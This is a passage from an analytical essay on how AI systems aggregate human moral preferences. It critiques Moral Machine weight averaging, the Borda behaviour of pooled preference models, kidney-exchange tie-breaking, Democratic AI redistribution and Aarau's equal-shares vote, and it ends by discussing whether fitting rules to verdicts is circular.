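where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If her modelled utilities differ by 0.2, she picks the better option 58% of the time. If they differ by 1.0, she picks it 84% of the time. The fitted β is the one that makes her actual answers most probable.

The third step exists because a car in an emergency has a split second to decide and cannot consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues replace them with one Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose weights are the average of the voters' weights,

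β̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ,

where βᵢ is voter i's list and N is the number of voters.

### Why the final voting rule makes no difference

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the fourth step doesn't require a choice between plurality, Borda and other common voting rules. Their theorem covers every rule that is anonymous (it ignores who cast which vote), neutral (it treats all options alike) and monotonic (moving a winner up in some rankings neither makes it lose nor lets a losing option win). These include all scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, as well as Copeland's rule and Maximin. If a profile comes from a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, every such rule selects the option with the highest μ, either alone or tied for first place.

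The proof depends on a relation between options called *swap-dominance*. Option a swap-dominates b if, for every ranking that places a above b, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition. In the club of 19 members described earlier, no option swap-dominates any other. For example, four members rank the options ABC and none ranks them BAC, which favours A over B, but three rank them ACB and six rank them BCA, which favours B over A. Plurality, Borda and Condorcet can therefore each pick a different winner for the club.

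A Thurstone–Mosteller model cannot produce such a profile. Suppose that μ_a is at least as high as μ_b, and take two utilities u and v, with u above v. The probability density for a getting u and b getting v, divided by the density for the reverse, is

exp(2(u − v)(μ_a − μ_b)),

which is never below 1. The other options' utilities are independent of these two and cancel out. Adding up over all the utilities that give a particular ranking shows that any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as its mirror image, so a swap-dominates b.

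A reasonable rule respects this relation, which we can prove by contradiction. Suppose a swap-dominates b, but some rule elects b and not a. Wherever a ranking with a above b has more voters than its mirror image, take the surplus voters and move b up in their rankings until it is just below a. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. Then move a down to where b started. Since a was already losing, it still loses. The result is the original profile with a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must now elect a, which contradicts a's loss.

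### The averaging step has already chosen

The theorem applies to the profile that the summary model generates, which can be quite different from the voters' own profile. Suppose three voters compare two options, and their modelled utilities for the first option minus the second are +0.2, +0.2 and −1.0. Two of the three prefer the first option, but the average difference is −0.2, so the summary model gives the second option the higher utility. In the profile it generates for step four, the second option gets 58% of the votes, and every rule the theorem covers accepts it.

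The system can thus overrule the majority even when there are only two options, because averaging the voters' weights is itself an aggregation rule. The averaged weights give each option the mean of the voters' modelled utilities, so the system ranks options by the utilitarian sum. The theorem makes the final rule irrelevant only because averaging has already, in effect, combined the voters into one.

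Noothigattu and colleagues justify the average with a second result, which shows that β̄ is the list of weights whose utilities come closest to the mean of the voters' utilities. But this result takes the mean as its target, so it doesn't support preferring the sum to another rule. They would have preferred to match the mean of the voters' profiles, but used utilities because they saw no straightforward way to compute that match.

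The model does not measure how much voters care, so its numbers are no evidence that the third voter in the example cares five times as much, which someone might offer as a defense of the result. A difference of 1.0 means that a voter would choose the same way 84% of the time, so the model treats consistency as if it were strength of feeling. A voter who flips a coin over a choice that torments her gets a difference of zero, and one who always follows a thoughtless habit gets a large one.

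The small number of answers makes this worse. Each voter gave about 14 answers on average, but the model has 23 weights, so it is easy to find weights that fit all of a voter's answers. Doubling those weights makes the same answers even more probable, so the answers put no upper limit on the size of the weights. A voter whose weights are twice as large has twice the influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models, but they believe that much of the noise cancels out across voters. This is plausible for random errors, but not for a systematic link between consistency and influence.

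The system also cannot reproduce the reversals that Ambuehl and Bernheim found, in which planners switched between two options when the rankings omitted a third option that almost nobody wanted. The averaged weights give each option a fixed score, so removing a losing option can never change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues call this property "stability" and prove it for Borda and Copeland's rule. They consider it desirable because a car would otherwise make glaringly inconsistent choices. The planners apparently saw nothing wrong with such choices, at least when the missing option had indicated how strongly people felt.

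### What the accuracy tests compared

Noothigattu and colleagues report high accuracy, but in every test the standard of correctness was another calculation.

| Test | Winner under test | Winner it had to match | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, simulated voters | Borda on models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter | Borda on the voters' true models | 84.3% |
| The same with 100 comparisons | Borda on the fitted models | Borda on the voters' true models | 92.4% |
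| Averaging, simulated voters | Highest utility under the averaged weights | Borda on the voters' separate models | Up to 93.9% |
| Averaging, Moral Machine | Highest utility under the averaged weights | Borda on the voters' separate models, estimated by sampling | 98.2% with two options, 95.1% with ten |

The learning tests used 20 simulated voters, ten features and five options. With 20 features, which is closer to the Moral Machine's 23, the results matched in only 74.6% of cases when each voter made 30 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues could not repeat this test on the real data, because nobody knows the visitors' true preferences over every possible option. In a related project on food donations, many voters answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted roughly 90% of individual answers. That is evidence that such models can describe a person's own choices well,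 but not evidence about how to combine different people's choices.

The averaging tests concern how voters are combined, but they would miss the problem in the example above. The benchmark uses the probability that each modelled voter would choose each option, rather than counting her as one full vote for the option she prefers. A voter with a difference of +0.2 therefore contributes only 0.58 of a vote to her preferred option.

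| Differences for the three voters | Option most voters prefer | Benchmark's support for the first option | Benchmark picks | Averaged weights pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2, +0.2, −1.0 | First | 44% | Second | Second |
| +1, +1, −3 | First | 56% | First | Second |

The first row would count as a success, even though both methods overrule the majority, and only the second as an error.

The simulated population also suited the method. Noothigattu and colleagues drew every voter's weights from one bell-shaped distribution. In a large population like this, the average voter, the median voter and the majority all favour the same option in any comparison between two. A population with a large moderate bloc and a small extreme one would have been a harder test. The Moral Machine's voters are real, but Moore and colleagues estimate that the sum and the product conflict in only 0.7% of its cases,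 which suggests that most dilemmas cannot be used to distinguish between aggregation rules.

Even perfect scores would have shown only that a fast calculation gives the same results as a slow one. To test whether the system combines people's views as they think it should, researchers would have to show people how the voters disagreed and ask for a verdict.

### Minorities and strategic voters

Averaging can also leave a minority with too little influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a simplified population of two groups, each with members who share the same weights. It scales all lists of weights to the same length, so they differ only in direction, and assumes that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The groups then disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle between their directions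 divided by 180 degrees. The average points between the two, and it sides with the minority in a share of these disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority's direction, divided by the angle between the groups' directions.

For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results when everyone reports honestly.

| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
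|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge. When the two directions are nearly opposite, most of the minority's weight cancels part of the majority's, which shortens the average without changing its direction.

Dishonest reporting makes the minority's position worse. Suppose the majority's true direction is due east and the minority's is due north. If both groups report honestly, the average points about 23 degrees north of east. If the majority instead reports a direction about 25 degrees south of east, the average points due east, as the majority wants. The minority can't do better than its honest report, so neither group has a reason to change its report, and the majority wins every dispute.

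Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every such equilibrium. If the minority's share is α, an equilibrium exists whenever the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30%. At wider angles, no pair of reports is stable, because one side can always gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that group members need not coordinate, as long as each knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

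The alternatives they consider have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following that person's weights also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the minority its proportional share on average. But the decision then depends on one randomly chosen person's views, which economists have called unattractive.

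These results depend on giving every person's weights the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues did not equalize the lengths, so in their system a minority with large weights can also overrule a majority, as the third voter does in the example. Averaging therefore does not reliably favor either the majority or the minority. Feffer and colleagues also assume that a minority should win disputes in proportion to its size. Many people would probably agree, but this is a principle about group outcomes, and it would be worth collecting people's verdicts on it too.

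### Pooling everyone's answers

A simpler method skips the individual models and fits one model to everybody's comparisons at once. Developers of chatbots commonly do this when they train a system on human feedback. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count. If p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b, the fitted model ranks the options in A by

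BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b),

which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option its own score.

The model gives each option a score û and predicts that people choose a over b with a probability that rises with û(a) − û(b). At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

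If the 19 club members compared every pair of options, a model fitted to their pooled answers would rank C first, as the Borda count does, even though B beats C in a head-to-head vote.

The outcome also depends on which comparisons people see, so whoever designs the questionnaire can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the Borda score when some options appear more often than others. The score weights each rival by how often it appears and treats an option as winning half its comparisons with itself. If A, B and C appear equally often in the club's comparisons, C leads B by 0.535 to 0.518. If A makes up 10% of appearances and B and C make up 45% each, B leads C by 0.514 to 0.501.

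Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A chatbot trained on the users' pooled comparisons therefore learns to leave the grants out, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the few who need the money. The utilitarian sum would be higher if the chatbot mentioned the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the sum from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the answers do not record how much is at stake for each person. Borda and the sum agree if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, which is clearly not the case in the grant example.

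Their remedy is to estimate a range of utilities for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a public data set in which some people had judged a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary model fitted to the mixture ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their estimated range cut this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. This ranking method is close to the minimum rule. It may be a sensible precaution against harmful answers, but the researchers chose it for its results, and the people who judged the answers never endorsed it as a way to settle their disagreements.

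A technical choice that looks minor can therefore lead to quite different rules for aggregating the same answers. In the earlier example, if each of the three voters names the option she prefers, pooling their answers gives the first option a two-to-one majority, whereas averaging their models makes the second option win.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Kidney exchanges match patients who have willing but incompatible donors, so that each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public opinion a much more limited role. Their algorithm maximized the number of transplants and used the public's preferences only to break ties between sets of matches that reached that maximum.

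Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which features of a patient such a policy morally ought and ought not to consider. People named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had given it as an example. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. Another 289 people then each judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients who differed in these three respects, which gave 8,092 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. In this model, a patient with score p beats one with score q with probability p/(p + q).

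| Patient | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, drinks rarely, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, drinks rarely, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
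| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Fitting the scores in this study amounted to a Borda vote, although Noothigattu and colleagues remarked that the study involves no voting. The share of comparisons that each patient won is a Borda score, and the fitted scores put the patients in the same order, as the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts.

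They also objected that the scores do not measure the benefit of saving a patient. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues shared this worry and tested it by replacing the scores with eight nearly equal ones in the same order. The simulated matches hardly changed. Only the order of the scores mattered, so the system did not depend on treating how often people agreed as a measure of how strongly they felt.

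Freedman and colleagues kept the number of transplants fixed for a similar reason. They had not asked participants whether two young patients should take precedence over three old ones, and they thought it inappropriate to use the scores for a question the data did not cover. The averaged Moral Machine weights, by contrast, apply to any combination of victims, including combinations unlike any that a given voter judged.

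Although the rule only broke ties, it had a large effect on which patients were matched. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard algorithm and the new one each matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs who are hard to match because of their blood types.

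The participants never saw these figures. Someone who would give a single kidney to a 30-year-old instead of a 70-year-old might still object to a policy that gives some types of patient little more than half the chance that others get. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using the scores in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and doctors. Their first survey did ask people what a policy should consider, while the Moral Machine asked only whom they would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their system's use of gender and profession is contentious.

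### Keeping the voters separate

If the summary step causes the problem, a system can leave it out. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 recorded Moral Machine answers and treated each country as a voter. In each of 100 decisions, every country approved whichever of 100 options its model scored highest.

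Chandak and colleagues compared several rules. Approval voting picks the option with the most approvals each time, so a bloc of 51% that always agrees wins every decision. Proportional rules take earlier decisions into account and are designed to give a bloc of 20% that always agrees about a fifth of the decisions. For comparison, they also fitted one combined model to an equal number of answers from every country.

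The combined model and approval voting made the same choice in 84% of the decisions. All five proportional rules matched them less often and spread satisfaction much more evenly between countries. Although the combined model was trained on equal samples, its choices mostly followed the views of the largest bloc rather than blending the countries' views in proportion. The choice of rule still matters when the voters are kept separate.

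Two features of the experiment limit this finding. Chandak and colleagues deliberately selected options on which the countries disagree, because the countries' preferences over random options were usually very similar. Each country also approved just one option, so approval voting amounted to plurality, which almost none of the Zurich planners followed. Borda or a rule with a higher middle score would have been closer to what people choose when they judge outcomes, and so a better comparison.

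The most recent system of this kind selects the set of options a society should permit, rather than a single winner. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) base this selection on how each person ranks the options and which ones she finds acceptable. They want a rule to block an option for any of three reasons: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. They tested several rules on data that included 137 voters with weights learned from the Moral Machine and 301 people surveyed about kidney allocation, with 60 simulated decisions for each group.

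The obvious rule is to permit any option that at least half the voters accept. In 37 of the 60 kidney decisions, but none of the Moral Machine decisions, this rule permitted an option that some minority should have been able to block, given its size. In all 120 decisions, a rule designed only to protect minorities permitted an option that fewer than half the voters accepted. In a typical kidney decision, only 8% of voters accepted the least popular option it permitted. A compromise rule, under which a minority's power to block an option shrinks as more people accept that option, avoided both problems.

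The three principles are axioms, so the experiment measures how often each rule breaks a standard that Dong and colleagues set in advance. This improves on a benchmark that only checks one calculation against another, because a rule can fail for a reason that people would care about. But the exact standard matters. Under the main principle for minorities, a tenth of the voters can block the tenth of the options they like least, and someone might think this gives them far too much power or far too little. Dong and colleagues suggest that future systems could automatically explain why they blocked an option, and that researchers could then examine whether people find the explanations plausible. People would then be judging something much closer to the rule itself.

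### The lack of agreed principles

Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting against the objection that it is a poor guide to ethics. Philosophers have argued for centuries about ethical principles without agreeing on any that a programmer could write down. A car must do something when its brakes fail, and in their view an approximation that society accepts is better than waiting for a proof. They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views may give better decisions than any one person's, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Since the vote decides only when nothing else does, programmers could add principles later, as people agree on them.

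Freedman and colleagues similarly argue that learning from cases spares engineers an arbitrary choice among moral theories, which are often too vague to apply. They add that people reject some of their own biases, so a system should consider only features that most people regard as relevant. Averaging cancels out mistakes only if they differ from person to person, so it doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share.

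These are good reasons to consult people about whom a car should spare, and they apply equally to how the answers should be combined, since people agree no more about that than about the ethics of accidents. Averaging the weights, pooling the comparisons and giving each bloc its proportional share reflect different views of what a group owes its members, and the designers of these systems chose among them by convenience or by axiom. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) questions whether researchers can elicit people's moral preferences accurately in the first place. But even perfect models of all 1.3 million visitors would not settle the example of the three voters. A planner who saw those voters' preferences, and an honest account of how strongly each one felt, could say which option the car should take. A few hundred such answers would provide evidence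 about the averaging step that the 18 million comparisons do not contain.

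## Testing a rule on the people it governs

The planners in Zurich had nothing to gain from their choices, but they did not have to live with the results. Other researchers have asked the people a rule governs to judge it. Those people's approval matters because a rule that its own subjects reject is hard to defend. But their approval is harder to interpret than a planner's verdict, since someone may approve of a rule because she thinks it is fair or because it benefits her.

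### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to share out money in a way that players would vote for. In each round of their investment game, four players receive coins. The "head" player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players.

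Koster and colleagues compared the network's rule with three familiar ones. If player i receives eᵢ coins and contributes cᵢ, and all four contribute C in total, these rules work as follows:

- The *strict egalitarian* rule gives every player 1.6·C/4.
- The *libertarian* rule gives player i 1.6·cᵢ, so she gets back her own contribution with its growth.
- The *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund in proportion to cᵢ/eᵢ, the fraction of her coins that each player contributed.

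Suppose the head player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Head player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A good rule also has to keep people contributing. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she puts in, and contributions fell from round to round. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, head players contributed less when the others were poorer.

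Koster and colleagues first trained simulated players to imitate how people had played earlier games. Each simulated player then voted between two rules, A and B, with the probability

Pr(she votes for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4·(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A is her total payout under A over ten rounds, divided by her endowment. The researchers trained the network to maximize the sum of these votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among a family of rules that included all three above. The trained network also rewarded players for the fraction they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half her coins.

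New groups of people then played ten rounds under each of two rules, voted for one of the rules, and played four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of governing those last rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. The table shows the network's share of the votes, as broken down in the supplement to Koster and colleagues' preprint. The "rational" rule came from a second network, trained with simulated players who only maximized their own earnings.

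| Coins for the head player and the others | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against "rational" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All votes | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

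The network's rule won overall against every rival, but it got only 44% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were most unequal. With unequal endowments, the "rational" rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the head player. It failed because the head player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone.

In a final experiment, 61 former players divided the fund themselves. They had up to an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won. The network still received 62.4% of the votes when it competed against them.

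### Consensus statements under three welfare functions

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) varied the welfare function inside a single system, whereas the investment game tested whole redistribution rules against each other. Small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each draft. The group then saw the highest-scoring draft, and each member rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale.

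The main version used the utilitarian mean. When participants rated its statements alongside the other members' opinions, they preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, all the members agreed with the same statement in 41% of cases.

Bakker and colleagues then selected statements under three functions: the utilitarian mean, the Bernoulli–Nash function (the Nash product with a baseline of zero) and the egalitarian function (the minimum rule). Statements selected for the highest predicted minimum should have had the highest actual minimum, and likewise for the other two functions. None of the functions showed this advantage. The only statistically significant difference was that the utilitarian statements had a higher minimum than the egalitarian ones.

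One possible explanation is that the functions seldom selected different drafts. All 16 drafts came from the same model and the same opinions, so the draft with the highest mean may often have had the highest minimum too. Bakker and colleagues favour a similar explanation, because their utilitarian statements had already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters. The sum and the product also rarely conflicted in the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated.

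The predictions may also have been too inaccurate. A mistake about one member partly averages out in the mean of five predictions, but it can determine which draft has the highest minimum. This would explain why the utilitarian function did better even by the egalitarian standard.

The training data made this problem worse. The second model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so it would have fitted the data equally well with 3 added to all of one person's scores. Suppose Ann's predicted scores for two drafts are 6 and 4, and Ben's are 3 and 4. The first draft has the higher mean and the second has the higher minimum. If 3 is added to Ben's scores, making them 6 and 7, the first draft has both the higher mean and the higher minimum. An arbitrary constant like this can change the other two choices but not the utilitarian one.

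The null result therefore doesn't show that the choice of welfare function is unimportant. To find out, a researcher would have to count how often the functions select different drafts and compare the ratings in those cases alone. The result also doesn't show which function people endorse. The participants rated how much they personally agreed with each statement, and the researchers calculated the group's welfare from those ratings. Even if the egalitarian statements had achieved the highest minimum rating, that would have confirmed only that the selection worked as designed, not that a group ought to adopt the statement with the highest minimum.

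### Majority voting and equal shares in Aarau

In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau asked residents to divide 50,000 francs among 33 projects that residents had proposed. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues helped to design the vote and surveyed residents before and after it, as they report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025). Each of the 1,703 voters distributed ten points among at least three projects.

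The standard majoritarian method funds the most popular projects that fit the budget. Aarau used the *method of equal shares*, which in effect gives each voter an equal share of the budget, here about 29 francs, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. "Wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project and cost 20,000 francs. About 34% of voters supported it, but their shares came to only about 16,800 francs. The project still lost after a further step raised everyone's share to use up leftover money. Equal shares funded 17 projects, whereas the standard method would have funded seven, including the one for bees.

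| Residents' opinion | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer equal shares to the standard method | 54% | 80% |
| Find equal shares fairer than the standard method | 45% | 89% |

These figures compare the same residents at both times. Most of the change came from seeing the outcomes, since an explanation of the methods added only about five percentage points. This supports asking people about outcomes, because residents who at first thought the standard method was fairer changed their minds once they saw what each method would fund in their own city.

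However, the questions in the two surveys differed somewhat. Before the vote, residents compared methods on an invented case with five voters and five projects, and one of the descriptions they ranked was "satisfy most voters", which makes a method sound attractive. After the vote, they saw three possible outcomes for Aarau, two of which came from versions of equal shares, so a resident choosing at random would have picked equal shares two times in three.

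The city had also been explaining its choice of method. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), which reports a laboratory experiment that influenced the design of the vote, the city said on its website after the vote that equal shares had funded 17 projects instead of seven and given every district some money. There was no comparison city that used the standard method and promoted it equally hard. Some residents may simply have grown used to the method their city had adopted.

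### Why approval is not a verdict

Pournaras and colleagues regard support from the losers as a sign of legitimacy. People who had backed the bee project still preferred equal shares and found it fairer. But each of them had supported at least two other projects, and more than half of all the projects won. Many of them may therefore have done better under equal shares than under the standard method, so their verdict may not have gone against their own interest.

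Residents who switched to equal shares tended to have their choices well represented among the winners, while those who switched away from it tended to have theirs poorly represented. Pournaras and colleagues attribute the changes to other differences between the two groups, such as altruism and willingness to compromise. But their evidence is a model that predicts who switched, which cannot separate the effect of holding these values from the effect of winning.

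Self-interest alone could have given equal shares a majority. In a later summary, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, Pournaras (2025) reports that the projects selected by equal shares satisfied the preferences of 75% of citizens, compared with 50% under the standard method. A method that funds more projects gives more people something they wanted, and those people tend to approve of the method. Their approval can be sincere, but an approval rate of 80% is about equally consistent with altruism and with satisfaction at getting what they wanted.

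The same problem arises in the investment game, where players knew before voting whether they were rich or poor and knew that this would not change. Koster and colleagues asked them afterwards which rule was fairer, which would benefit most players and which would benefit them personally. All three answers predicted their votes, but the answer about personal benefit predicted them best by far. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

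These votes are therefore more like case votes than verdicts, although the players were voting on rules. Suppose a new rule would give three poor players slightly more and the head player much less, and it wins three votes to one. The three may think the rule is right for the group, or they may only want the money. A planner would vote for it only because they thought it was right for the group.

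Approval also depends on the alternatives. The network got 66% or 54% of the vote, depending on which alternative the researchers paired it with. In Aarau, equal shares only had to look better than a method that would have spent 40% of the budget on a single project. Another proportional method might have been more popular still. Planners' choices also depend on the available options, but the profiles in Zurich tested many rules at once, while each vote in the investment game compared only two.

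### Majority voting as the standard

The network's redistribution rule turns contributions into payouts, so it is not strictly an aggregation rule. The experiment's aggregation rule combined the players' preferences between redistribution rules, and Koster and colleagues fixed it in advance when they made votes the quantity the network maximized.

This choice affects what the network can learn. Suppose a change to the rule raises three players' relative payouts by 1 each and lowers the fourth player's by 5. The formula for simulated votes gives each of the first three players a 0.80 probability of voting for the change, and the fourth a probability near zero. The expected total is 2.4 votes out of four, so training treats the change as an improvement, even though the players' relative payouts fall by 2 in total. If the fourth player lost 50 instead of 5, the expected total would drop by less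 than a thousandth of a vote.

In the investment game, the head player had some protection because she could stop contributing, which hurt everyone. A minority without such leverage would lack that protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest changing the objective to prevent this, much as laws protect minorities. Someone would then have to decide how much protection to give, and deciding by majority vote would raise the same problem again.

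A high vote share is therefore evidence that the training achieved its aim. It does not support majority voting itself, and someone who thinks the group should have the largest total or the highest minimum has no reason to accept vote share as the test. The same caution applies to newer work, such as the learned auctions and tax policies that *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews, because someone has to choose what each system maximizes.

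### The claim of those affected

Defenders of these studies can reply that only the people who live under a rule are entitled to judge it. Aarau's residents were dividing their own city's money, and it would be odd to give more weight to the opinions of disinterested students in Zurich. Bakker and colleagues make a related point about earlier systems for summarizing opinions, whose developers asked third parties whether the summaries made sense. They argue that this doesn't address whether a system serves people's preferences, because the developers never went back to the people who gave the opinions. Koster and colleagues argue that a vote relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of having to choose the goal themselves.

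Those affected also know things that a planner doesn't. A planner who saw only the payouts of the "rational" rule in an early round might have admired how much it gave the poor. Players who spent ten rounds under it saw the fund shrink. They also knew how it felt to contribute most of their coins and receive little in return, which a planner couldn't learn from a table of rankings.

These are strong reasons to give people a say over the rules that govern them, and perhaps to let them reject a rule that a planner would choose. But having a right to decide doesn't make someone a reliable judge of what is fair to everyone. Courts exclude judges from cases in which they have a stake, while accepting that the parties deserve a hearing. The reply also isn't a reason to favour majorities, since the head player who loses most is affected as much as the three who outvote her.

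Researchers could get some of the advantages of both methods by asking people who know a rule from experience to judge it for others. The 61 former players who divided the fund almost fit this description, but they earned £2 for each vote they won, so they had a reason to please three players at the expense of the fourth. If the researchers had paid them a flat fee and asked which division was right for the group, their choices would have been verdicts.

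## Is fitting a rule to verdicts circular?

Suppose researchers pay disinterested judges a flat fee, collect several thousand verdicts and find that a scoring rule with a middle score of 0.65 reproduces most of them. A critic may object that citing this agreement as a reason to adopt the rule is circular, because the researchers chose the rule to fit the verdicts.

The circularity complaint combines several worries. The rule may be unnecessary, since people already have the verdicts. There may be no way to test it. It may describe what people think without showing that they are right. The hardest worry to answer is that judges disagree with one another, so the researchers may need an aggregation rule before they can fit one.

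### What a rule adds

Even if the verdicts set the standard, a rule can do more than repeat them or get them wrong, because nobody can judge every case. A rule fitted to a few dozen verdicts also gives an answer for the cases nobody has judged. One person could judge all 42 profiles for five people and three options in an afternoon, but the club of 19 members could produce 7,084 profiles with three options and about 18.6 billion with four, counted in the same way.

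The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this defence of general principles in an essay on why people should systematize their moral views, but does not find it fully satisfying. He replies that we usually have some intuition about a new case when it comes up, and that when we don't, we can work out what to do then. This is a fair reply for one person making her own decisions, but a kidney exchange that matches patients every day can't convene a panel for each decision, and its patients can reasonably ask to know in advance how it will decide.

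Fitting a rule can also expose conflicts between verdicts that each look reasonable alone. Suppose three people rank the options CBA and two rank them ABC, and a judge picks C, the majority's favourite. In another group, four people rank the options CBA and one ranks them ABC, and she picks B as a compromise. Under a scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for last, her first verdict requires a middle score of at most 0.6 and her second requires at least 0.8. The only difference between the groups is that one more person in the second ranks C first instead of last, so her verdicts make C lose when it has more support. Once she notices this, she will probably want to change one of her answers, although the conflict alone doesn't determine which.

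### Testing a rule on other verdicts

Matching the verdicts that researchers used to fit a rule is not evidence for the rule, but they can test it on other verdicts, where it could fail. In Zurich, the fitted rules predicted held-out choices better than randomly assigned rules did, and rules fitted to choices about work also helped to predict choices about political parties. Neither result would have been likely if the planners had chosen on a whim. It is therefore not circular to claim, on this evidence, that a rule describes how someone judges.

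Accurately predicting held-out verdicts cannot show that the person who gave them judges well. Suppose judges tend to overlook whoever appears last in a table. A rule that gives the last person half the normal weight will then predict new verdicts better than one that weights everyone equally, because the same habit influenced both the new verdicts and those used to fit the rule. As Carlsmith remarks, ethics is not about self-prediction, and people can make moral mistakes predictably.

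Researchers can catch some shared mistakes by varying the conditions. If they shuffle the rows and the judges neglect a different person, the table's layout caused the neglect. Ambuehl and Bernheim used three displays partly to check for such effects. But we count the effect as a mistake only because we already believe that a person's place in a table shouldn't matter. We did not get that belief from the fitted rule, and we would keep it even if a rule that violated it predicted verdicts better.

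### Goodman's virtuous circle

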